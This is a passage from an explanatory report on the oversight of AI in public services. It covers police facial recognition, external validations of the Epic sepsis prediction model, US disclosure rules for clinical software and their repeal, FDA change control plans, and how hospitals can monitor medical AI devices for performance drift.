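Police argue that the technology finds dangerous people whom officers would otherwise miss. The Met made 962 arrests through live facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025. Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 more arrests over six months, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap. The Home Office says crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but the fall in crime is much weaker evidence that they reduce crime, because the figures include no comparison with similar areas without cameras.

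Critics object to how many people police scan to make these arrests. Hampshire's force scanned 406,001 faces in a year and recorded 26 arrests, or about one for every 15,600 faces. The campaign group Big Brother Watch wants the government to stop expanding the technology until the new safeguards are in place, and says codes of practice offer little accountability when police break them. Twelve rights groups have asked for a judge or another independent authority to approve each live deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*.

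Mike Neville, a former Met detective who founded a unit of officers with an exceptional memory for faces, thinks that forces should spend more on people. In New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026), he cites figures in which software accounted for only 2,126 of the 10,431 suspects whom the Met identified from images in a year. The figures show that the Met still depends heavily on officers who are good at recognising faces, but not which method is better, since the two may have been used on different images.

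The critics' case for a pause seems stronger for database searches than for live cameras. A force can immediately reduce false alerts on the street by raising the threshold and shortening the watchlist, and the person it stops can show identification within minutes. Database searches still use software with a known bias, and a mistake can lead to an arrest at home. Until that software is replaced, forces could require a second operator to check results without knowing the first one's answer, and require evidence beyond the photos before any arrest. In its announcement, the government promises independent tests of the technology but mentions none for the officers who check its results.

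## A sepsis warning system in American hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. It contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research linking each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. Software that warned doctors a few hours sooner could therefore prevent many deaths.

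The Epic Sepsis Model is designed to warn hospitals of sepsis. Its maker, Epic Systems, is a Wisconsin company with no connection to the privacy organisation EPIC. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *AI Model for Predicting Sepsis Showed Little Benefit Over Human Prediction* (2024), Epic's record software serves 54% of patients in the United States. Unlike an employer with a hiring tool, a hospital can usually find out later which cases the model missed.

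### From score to alert

Epic built the original model on records from three health care organisations and released it in 2018. It is a penalised logistic regression, a formula that weights each input and adds up the results, with a penalty during training that keeps the weights small. The inputs come from the patient's record and include antibiotics, which later became a problem.

The software recalculates each patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 20 minutes. Epic suggested that hospitals set the alert threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, chose 6. The alert prompts a clinician to consider treatment but doesn't order any, so the clinician can ignore it. Many hospitals also let staff mute further alerts about the same patient for some hours.

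Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone outside Epic had published a test of it, probably in large part because it came with record software they already used. Testing it takes work because someone has to establish which past patients had sepsis and when it began. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) notes that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients.

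### The 2021 test at Michigan Medicine

An external validation drew attention to the problem. This kind of test uses data from a place or time that the developer did not use to build the system. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model's scores for 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

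Researchers usually summarise such a model's performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, counting ties as half. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUROC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its documentation and in other data released with outside researchers.

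At the threshold of 6, sensitivity was 33%, specificity was 83% and positive predictive value was 12%. Those rates imply roughly these numbers of stays:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 840 | 1,710 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,100 | 29,800 | 35,903 |

Staff would have received alerts about 18% of all patients. About seven in eight of those alerts were false, and the model still missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, so a nurse could reasonably have learned to ignore the alerts.

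*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* supports Michigan's result. It combined three studies of the original model, covering 922,754 cases, and found an AUROC of 0.65. The results varied so much between hospitals that this average is of little use for predicting how the model would perform at any particular one.

### What counts as sepsis

Epic's figures could also be correct, because no single laboratory test can show whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers have to choose a definition. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. But in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he objected that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

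A billing code covers the whole hospital stay and doesn't show the hour sepsis began. It also depends on a doctor's diagnosis, and diagnosed patients have usually received antibiotics, which are one of the model's inputs. Billing codes are therefore likely to make the model look more accurate than it is. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Cull and others that used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for the original model, at the top of Epic's range. But that study took place at a different hospital, so the definition of sepsis may not explain the whole difference.

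Dutta and colleagues measured the effect of the definition more cleanly by applying three definitions of sepsis to the same patients. They studied 198,494 visits to nine Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024, using a revised model that Epic released in November 2022. The definitions were Sepsis-3, which is the usual one in research; SEP-1, which comes from the federal measure of hospital quality; and the Adult Sepsis Event, which public health officials use to track the illness.

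| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Positive predictive value at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning before onset | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

A company could truthfully advertise an AUROC of 0.94 or 0.85 for the same software at the same hospitals, depending on how it defined sepsis. The definition that gave the highest AUROC also gave a much lower positive predictive value than Sepsis-3, partly because fewer than half as many cases meet it.

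The AUROC also depends on which patients are included. About two thirds of the visits were to an emergency department and ended without admission to the hospital. A model can easily give a patient with a sprained ankle a lower score than one with sepsis, and each such comparison raises the AUROC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89. A hospital that wants warnings on its wards needs the figure for admitted patients.

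### Counting patients or counting predictions

Suppose a patient's score triggers an alert on Monday morning, falls again, and triggers another at noon on Wednesday, three hours before sepsis begins. A researcher who counts patients records one success, while one who counts predictions and checks whether sepsis followed within eight hours records a false alert on Monday and a correct one on Wednesday. The second method is closer to what the patient's nurse experienced because it includes the false alert.

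In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the revised model by patient and by prediction, using 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. They found an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every correct one when they counted patients, compared with an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts when they counted predictions.

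The count by patient favours the model because it treats patients with and without sepsis differently. For patients who developed sepsis, the researchers used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored earlier false alerts. For the others, they used the highest score of the whole stay. Most of those stays were short, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so there was little time for a false alert.

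The right count depends on how the hospital uses the alerts. Counting patients makes sense if one alert puts a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, but the hospital needs to count individual predictions if each alert is supposed to make a doctor consider antibiotics now.

When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. An early false alert can suppress a later correct one. Wong, Currey and colleagues still recommend some form of muting, because their own simulation showed that it greatly reduced the number of alerts. A hospital that mutes alerts should at least have someone watch the patient during the muted period, or let a sharp rise in the score trigger an alert despite the muting.

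### Warnings that arrive after the doctor has acted

Even a correct alert can be useless. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at noon and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The model uses the antibiotic order as an input, and at 12:20 the patient's score reaches the alert threshold. At 1:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An ordinary validation would count this as a successful prediction made 40 minutes early, although the alert gave the doctor no new information.

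*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the original model's accuracy came from cases like this. The study used 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis) before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then calculated the model's performance with three different cut-offs.

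| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of patients with an alert had sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients, so an alert at that stage did not help staff identify who was at risk.

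Some of this fall occurs because an earlier cut-off leaves less data, which makes prediction harder for any model. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The shortage of early data may therefore account for more than half of the drop in Epic's AUROC, and the model's dependence on what clinicians had done may account for much of the rest.

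The strictest cut-off may also be too strict, because doctors sometimes order a lactate test without strongly suspecting sepsis, and that test was the first order in almost half of the cases. But when the researchers ignored test orders and counted every prediction before the first antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was still only 0.55.

Timing matters to validity because the system is meant to give early warning, and predictions made after a doctor already suspects sepsis are no evidence that it does. A provider could still truthfully declare an AUROC of 0.87 for this model, so a useful declaration has to include which predictions the provider counted.

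The official onset of sepsis may come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. They knew the cases were part of a study, so they were probably quicker to suspect an infection than they would be on a busy ward. Still, a warning three hours before the official onset may come after a clinician would already have started antibiotics.

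### Epic's replies and the revised model

Jercich reported at the time, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that Epic disputed the 2021 study. After Kamran and colleagues published their results, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in other clinical settings, with different workflows, and had published findings that it benefited patients.

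An alert with a mediocre AUROC could still save lives if it made staff look again at patients they had stopped worrying about, but the evidence for this is thin. Cull and colleagues found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after one hospital introduced alerts from the original model. Dutta and colleagues warn that this study compared two periods and identified sepsis from billing codes. Staff who are more alert to sepsis also diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if nobody's treatment improves. Burgin and colleagues found that patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner with the model.

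Epic's revised model is a better answer to the critics. It combines many decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it, and a hospital can train it on its own patients. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by the Sepsis-3 criteria rather than by billing codes. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems that had each adjusted the model to local data. Andrew Wong had also led the critical 2021 study.

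| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

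Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests, so its figures were about right this time. The original model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. The revised model's scores fell only slightly when the researchers excluded predictions made after clinicians acted, which suggests that it depends less on clinicians' suspicions than the original did. Dutta and colleagues found something similar, although the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test.

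The thresholds in the table are the best argument for local testing. A threshold of 14 catches 60% of sepsis cases in Michigan, but at Emory a threshold of 37 catches the same share. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients with sepsis.

The good results exclude patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour without one. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The model's sensitivity was 60% among the rest, so it caught about 42% of the total, although many of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that staff would have recognized it without the software.

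The alerts were also live during the study. An alert can lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which count towards the Sepsis-3 definition, so the alerts could have helped create some of the cases counted as correct predictions. The recorded rate of sepsis didn't rise at any of the four systems, which makes a large effect unlikely. Mass General Brigham avoided the problem by running the model without showing its output to clinicians, and found a comparable AUROC.

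Most alerts are still false, and the study did not measure whether the revised model saves lives. In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the revised model, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. This was four years after the Michigan study and more than a year after Kamran and colleagues had found the original no better than chance at its intended task.

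### What record software had to disclose

Hospitals had to look for these studies themselves. In January 2024, the US government adopted a rule, known as HTI-1, that put some information about predictive tools inside the software. The rule came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, or ONC (2024), the part of the health department that sets the requirements for certified record software. Hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments, so the large vendors have to comply.

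Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the rule did not require vendors to offer predictive tools, but that those that did had to supply "source attributes", facts meant to let users judge whether a tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. Like the EU's duty of transparency, the rule set no minimum accuracy.

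Earlier rules on decision support had required vendors to disclose only a bibliographic citation, the developer, the source of funding, and the dates of release and revision. HTI-1 added the tool's output, its intended use, uses outside its scope, and descriptions of the training and test data. It also covered measures of performance, any external validation, and plans for monitoring and updates. Vendors had until 31 December 2024 to make this information available in plain language. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) states that users had to be able to reach it directly on the screen, by clicking through, or by following a link. It was meant for the staff who use the software, and patients would not normally see it.

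### Would the disclosures have helped in 2021?

Suppose HTI-1 had applied when a hospital was deciding whether to switch on the original model in early 2021, before the Michigan study came out. Researchers have since reported enough for us to work out roughly what Epic's entries would have contained.

| Source attribute | Likely entry | Value as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and release date | Epic Systems, 2018 | None |
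| Output | A score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis | High if the entry explained that "sepsis" meant a billing code, otherwise none |
| Intended use | Early warning of sepsis in hospital patients | None |
| Use of data on demographics, social circumstances and health status | A list of any such inputs | None, because antibiotics are not in these categories |
| Training and test data | Records from three health care organisations | Some, for a hospital with different patients |
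| Performance | An AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 | Worse than none, because it was reassuring |
| External validation | Epic's work with researchers at other health systems, or nothing | High for a reader who noticed that no independent team had tested the model |
| Monitoring and updates | Epic's plans, if it had any | Some, if the entry left local checks to the hospital |

The entry on external validation would have been the most useful, but the rule let a vendor state that this information was not available. A careful hospital would have responded by running its own test, but a less careful one would have switched the model on because its AUROC looked respectable.

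The disclosures would not have revealed the most serious fault. Because ONC was concerned about unfair treatment, HTI-1 required vendors to disclose whether a tool used a patient's race or housing situation, but it had no separate entry for inputs that reveal what the doctor already suspects. It also didn't require vendors to state when the tool made the predictions behind its performance figures. Adding those two items, together with the definition of the outcome, would have made the disclosures much more informative for very little extra work.

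They would have been more valuable after 2021, when there were outside results to report. If the vendor had kept the entry up to date, a hospital still using the original model could have clicked through from the alert and found an AUROC of 0.63 from an independent evaluation.

### The repeal

ONC has now removed the requirement through a rule known as HTI-5, which it proposed in December 2025 and published in final form on 28 October 2026. The proposal drew more than 6,400 comments. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), the final rule drops every source attribute for predictive tools and the duty on vendors to manage those tools' risks. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, so vendors must keep providing the information until then.

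ONC dropped many of its other proposed cuts after the comments but kept this one. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the agency kept it because developers had said most clinical users did not engage with the information. The law firm Reed Smith adds that the proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The health department expects the whole rule, which covers much more than AI, to save over $1.5 billion in regulatory costs.

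A committee that reads the entries once before installing a tool can protect thousands of patients, even if, as seems likely, few clinicians read them. A nurse responding to an alert has no time to study training data, but the nurse doesn't decide whether to use the model. At Michigan Medicine, a committee chose the threshold. Counting how many clinicians open a page does not measure the benefit of a committee reading it. The evidence that few clinicians read the entries also comes from companies that had to pay for the disclosures.

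The American Hospital Association asked ONC to leave the decision support rules as they were, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures they would have to vet AI tools themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). The California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label. Legal 500 also reports that ONC assumes vendors will invest the savings from dropping the requirement in new technology, so hospitals can't expect lower prices. ONC has suggested that it may return to the oversight of AI in its next rule, HTI-6, which it could propose before the end of the year.

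Until then, hospitals will have to ask for the information in their contracts. A large health system can do this and also run a model silently for a few months, comparing the scores with what happened, as Mass General Brigham did with 5,832 cases of sepsis. Small hospitals have less bargaining power and far fewer cases. The two small rural hospitals in that study had 102 cases between them in five and a half months. If one had 50 cases and the model caught 30, the model's true sensitivity there could plausibly be from 46% to 72%. A hospital of that size needs results from elsewhere to know whether the model works, but from 28 December the certification rules will no longer require its software to show such results.

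## Medical devices that change after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and reviews most AI devices before they go on sale. It had authorised more than 1,600 of them by December 2026, according to ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that tests medical equipment. BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine* reports that radiology accounted for 76% of the total in April.

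The evidence behind an authorisation covers the software as the manufacturer tested it. Manufacturers later retrain their software, and hospitals buy new scanners or start treating different patients. The FDA has a well-developed procedure for retraining but is still working out how anyone should check that a device keeps performing well.

### What the FDA reviews

Intended use determines whether the FDA regulates a product. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, explains that AI counts as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Software for scheduling or billing normally doesn't count.

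The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk), and the class largely determines how much evidence a manufacturer needs. Most Class I devices need no review before sale. A Class II device usually goes through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. If a low- or moderate-risk device is too novel to have an equivalent, the manufacturer can use the De Novo procedure, and later products can claim equivalence to that device. A Class III device generally needs premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must show directly that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

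BioSpace describes a shift from De Novo to 510(k) as more AI products become available for comparison. A company with new software for reading mammograms can often test it on stored images and compare the results with an older product's. This is much cheaper than a trial, but the company never has to show that the software helps women live longer or reduces unnecessary biopsies.

Some decision-support software is exempt from review because Congress excluded it from the definition of a device. According to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, this software must work with medical information but must not process medical images or signals. It must also be intended to support health professionals with recommendations, and they must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently. A program that suggests an antibiotic after analysing a patient's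 chart might qualify, but software that reads mammograms cannot, because it processes medical images.

The FDA relaxed its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. Software that offers only one recommendation can now avoid enforcement if only one option is clinically appropriate, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026). The FDA also removed the risk of automation bias and the urgency of the decision from the part of the guidance on judging whether software merely supports a professional. In Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software*, the law firm Arnold & Porter expects companies to be able to sell more AI tools without review.

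Removing automation bias from consideration is hard to justify. The exclusion makes sense only if professionals check the recommendations, and the radiologists described earlier often followed wrong advice that they were qualified to reject. A tool for emergencies might still fail the last criterion, since a doctor with thirty seconds to decide can't review much. But an exempt tool built into a hospital's record software will also lose its HTI-1 disclosures on 28 December, so the hospital will have neither an FDA review nor a standard description of the tool.

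### Planning a change in advance

A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply to the FDA again. If every retraining of an AI model required this, companies would put off useful updates. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, the FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, years before Congress authorised them, according to a briefing by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

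The FDA's nonbinding *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, include a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their impact.

Suppose a company is applying to sell software that marks suspicious mammograms for a radiologist. It has tested the software on scanners from two manufacturers, but it expects hospitals to start buying a third manufacturer's scanner, which produces higher-contrast images. Its application therefore includes a plan for retraining the software. The figures in this example are invented.

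The description of modifications limits what the company may change. It could allow the company to retrain the model once a year on images from the new scanner, but a promise to "improve performance on new equipment" would be too vague for the FDA to assess. Healthcare Dive notes that changes must also stay within the device's intended use, so the company couldn't use the plan to let the software dismiss mammograms that no radiologist has seen.

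The modification protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, according to National Law Review. For data management, the company might collect images from the new scanner at eight hospitals and reserve all the images from three of them for the final test. It would count a cancer only if a biopsy had confirmed it, and count a woman as healthy only if a later mammogram was also clear. The retraining section would state which parts of the model may change and when training must stop.

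The performance section sets the pass marks before the company has any results. Suppose the 95% interval for sensitivity on the new scanner must lie entirely above 85%. If the retrained software finds 270 of 300 cancers, its sensitivity is 90% and the interval runs from about 86% to 93%, so it passes. If it finds 45 of 50, its sensitivity is still 90%, but the interval starts at about 79%, so it fails. The rule prevents the company from relying on a test that is too small. The company also needs a pass mark for specificity.

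Retraining can damage a model's existing abilities, so the protocol should include a test on the two older scanners. The company might promise that sensitivity on those scanners will fall by no more than two percentage points. The update procedures would explain how hospitals will learn about the new version, how the instructions for use will change, and how to restore the old version if something goes wrong.

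In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits against the risks. More hospitals could use the software, but it might miss cancers in dense breast tissue, or flag so many images from the new scanner that radiologists stop paying attention. The company must explain how the protocol deals with each risk. If the protocol has no test of sensitivity in dense tissue, for example, the company should add one before it applies.

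Two years later, the company retrains the model. The new version passes on the new scanner but finds 262 of 300 cancers on the older ones, where the previous version found 272. Sensitivity has fallen by more than three percentage points, so the company cannot release the update under the plan. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, explains that a manufacturer must carry out changes exactly as the plan prescribes and that any departure requires a new application. The company can try again if the plan allows it, but it should use fresh test images, because a version could eventually pass by luck after repeated attempts on the same 300 cancers.

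The main weakness is that the FDA reviews the plan in advance but doesn't have to see the results before the new version reaches patients. The agency can inspect the company's records later, but until then it relies on the quality of the protocol. A vague protocol would give the company too much freedom to judge its own changes.

### Planned changes under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which does not include changes the provider planned for in the initial assessment. For systems that continue to learn after release, the article adds that changes do not count if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The mammogram company could therefore describe its yearly retraining in that documentation and avoid a new assessment under the Act each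 time.

The Act is less specific than the FDA about what such a plan should contain. It calls for a detailed description of the changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant, but it doesn't prescribe a separate protocol or impact assessment. The test thresholds that Article 9 requires could serve the same purpose as the pass marks in the example.

The larger difference is that an outside body assesses most AI medical devices in the EU and can reject a plan that is too vague, while the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance. Nobody outside the company has to approve its plan before the sale. The provider could write that it will "retrain the model on recent applications as needed" and then argue that almost any later version was planned. A regulator could reject that argument, but only after employers had started using the new version.

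A hospital can also make a substantial modification. If it retrains the mammogram reader on its own patients' data and the provider never planned for this, the hospital may become the provider under Article 25. European medical device law has its own rules on changes, so a change covered by a plan that satisfies the AI Act may still need approval under those rules.

### Inputs, outputs and confirmed outcomes

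Change control plans cover changes the manufacturer makes to the software, so they don't show when unmodified software is getting worse. The FDA calls this "performance drift" and lists changes in clinical practice among its causes, according to the trade magazine 24x7. A manufacturer or hospital can look for drift in the software's inputs, its outputs, or what doctors later learn about the patients.

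Monitoring the inputs gives the earliest warning. A program can compare the contrast and brightness of new mammograms with those of the training images, and it may detect a new scanner on the first day. But many input changes are harmless, so this method produces false alarms. It also misses concept drift. If pathologists reclassify a type of early growth from harmless to cancer, the images look the same as before, but the software now gives the wrong answer for some of them.

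The outputs are just as quick to check, but a serious decline in accuracy can be hard to see in them. Suppose 1% of the women screened have cancer and the software has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It would flag about 1,080 of every 10,000 women. If its sensitivity fell to 80%, it would miss twice as many cancers but still flag about 1,070 women, and chance alone often changes such a total by 30 or more. A fall in specificity is much easier to detect from the outputs. If specificity fell to 80% instead, the software would flag nearly twice as many women.

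A hospital can measure sensitivity directly from confirmed outcomes, but these arrive late and are often incomplete. The hospital examines flagged women further, so it soon learns which of them have cancer. It may not learn about a cancer that both the software and the radiologist missed until the woman develops symptoms a year later. If the hospital counted only cancers among women the software had flagged, the software's sensitivity would always appear to be 100%.

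Even a confirmed diagnosis depends on somebody's judgement. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses a blood cancer whose diagnosis requires at least 10% of bone marrow cells to be of a certain type. Experienced specialists classify borderline cells differently, sometimes enough to change the diagnosis. The software's measured sensitivity could therefore rise or fall because a hospital hired a new specialist.

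Gitau also warns that an average can hide failure in one group. Suppose 10% of cancers come from women examined on the new scanner, and the software finds only half of those but 90% of the rest. Its overall sensitivity is 86%, which looks like a small decline. Detecting that decline reliably from the overall figure would take about 386 confirmed cancers, whereas about ten cancers from the new scanner would usually be enough to reveal the problem. A hospital should therefore record which scanner produced each image and check each scanner's results separately.

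### How many patients a test needs

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. A standard approximation gives the number of confirmed cancers it needs:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The figure 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm in a one-sided test, which can detect only a decline, and 0.842 comes from the 80% chance of detection. If 1% of women have cancer, the hospital has to screen about 6,900 women to find 69 cases, and it would have to screen far more to detect a smaller decline.

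| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Confirmed cancers needed | Women screened |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 253 | 25,300 |
| 80% | 69 | 6,900 |
| 70% | 20 | 2,000 |

The hospital would raise the alarm if the software missed 12 or more of the 69 cancers. This rule has a 4% risk of a false alarm and a 75% chance of detecting the decline. These figures don't match the targets exactly because the number of missed cancers must be a whole number.

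A hospital that screens 2,000 women a year would need almost three and a half years to collect enough cases. Twenty such hospitals could collect them in about nine weeks, plus the time needed for missed cancers to be discovered. Pooling data is therefore the only realistic way for small hospitals to detect a moderate decline, although the pooled data could hide a problem at a single hospital.

Checking more often also makes false alarms more likely. If the manufacturer ran a separate test on new cases every month, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if the software's performance never declined. A stricter threshold for each test would lower that chance, but the manufacturer would then need more cases to detect a real decline.

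### What manufacturers disclose

A hospital needs the manufacturer's results to compare them with its own. The FDA publishes a summary for most authorised devices, but researchers have found that many of these summaries give very little detail.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) examined 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. Only 24% of the devices' summaries gave sensitivity, and 22% gave specificity. Nearly half did not describe the study design, over 95% did not include demographic information, and fewer than 1% reported patient outcomes.

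*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) covers 903 devices. The summaries of 505 devices reported a clinical performance study. Of those 505 summaries, 29% gave results by sex and 23% addressed age groups. *Navigating FDA's AI Revolution*, a guide for device companies, calls the lack of such data a "material gap".

The FDA receives much more than it publishes, so a missing figure doesn't mean the manufacturer never did the test. But a hospital sees only the published summary and whatever the company chooses to provide. Without the original sensitivity, the hospital can't tell whether a sensitivity of 80% is a decline or normal for the product. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, wants suppliers to provide something like a nutrition label.

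### Recalls and incident reports

Branden Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 60 of the 950 devices authorised by November 2024 had been recalled, 182 times in total, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall in the United States can mean a software correction as well as removal from the market, so the number doesn't show how much harm the devices did. The timing suggests that testing before sale missed problems that appeared soon after hospitals began using the devices.

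Lin and colleagues found 489 incident reports for the 691 devices they studied, of which 458 concerned malfunctions, 30 injuries and one a death. All of the reports involved just 36 devices. The lack of reports for the other 655 does not show that they were safe. Staff notice when a scanner breaks down and can report it, but when software misses a cancer that the radiologist also misses, there is nothing unusual to report. If the cancer appears a year later, people may not connect it with the software. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) concluded that the FDA's reporting system is insufficient for assessing whether AI devices are safe and effective.

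In August 2026, ECRI began accepting reports of AI errors through its own reporting network. Its announcement (ECRI, 2026) describes a survey of 124 people, most of them responsible for safety, quality or compliance in health care. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% weren't sure. Nine percent said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small, and it covers chatbots and note-taking software as well as devices. The 35% is the most worrying result, because people who can't tell whether an AI system made a mistake won't report one.

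### Who should monitor

The FDA has no general rule requiring manufacturers to measure an AI device's accuracy after release, whereas Article 72 of the EU's AI Act will require it. In September 2025 the FDA asked how to measure real-world performance, and it received more than 100 responses, according to MedTech Dive.

AdvaMed, an industry association, argued that existing quality management rules provide "robust mechanisms" for surveillance and that duplicating them could harm both safety and innovation. It also said that no single method would suit every device. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, may not need monitoring.

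AdvaMed is right that a mammogram reader and a glucose monitor need different checks, but its argument for leaving locked models unchecked is weak. Models that update themselves bring additional risks, but a locked model is still fully exposed to distribution shift because it cannot adapt when, for example, a hospital buys a new scanner.

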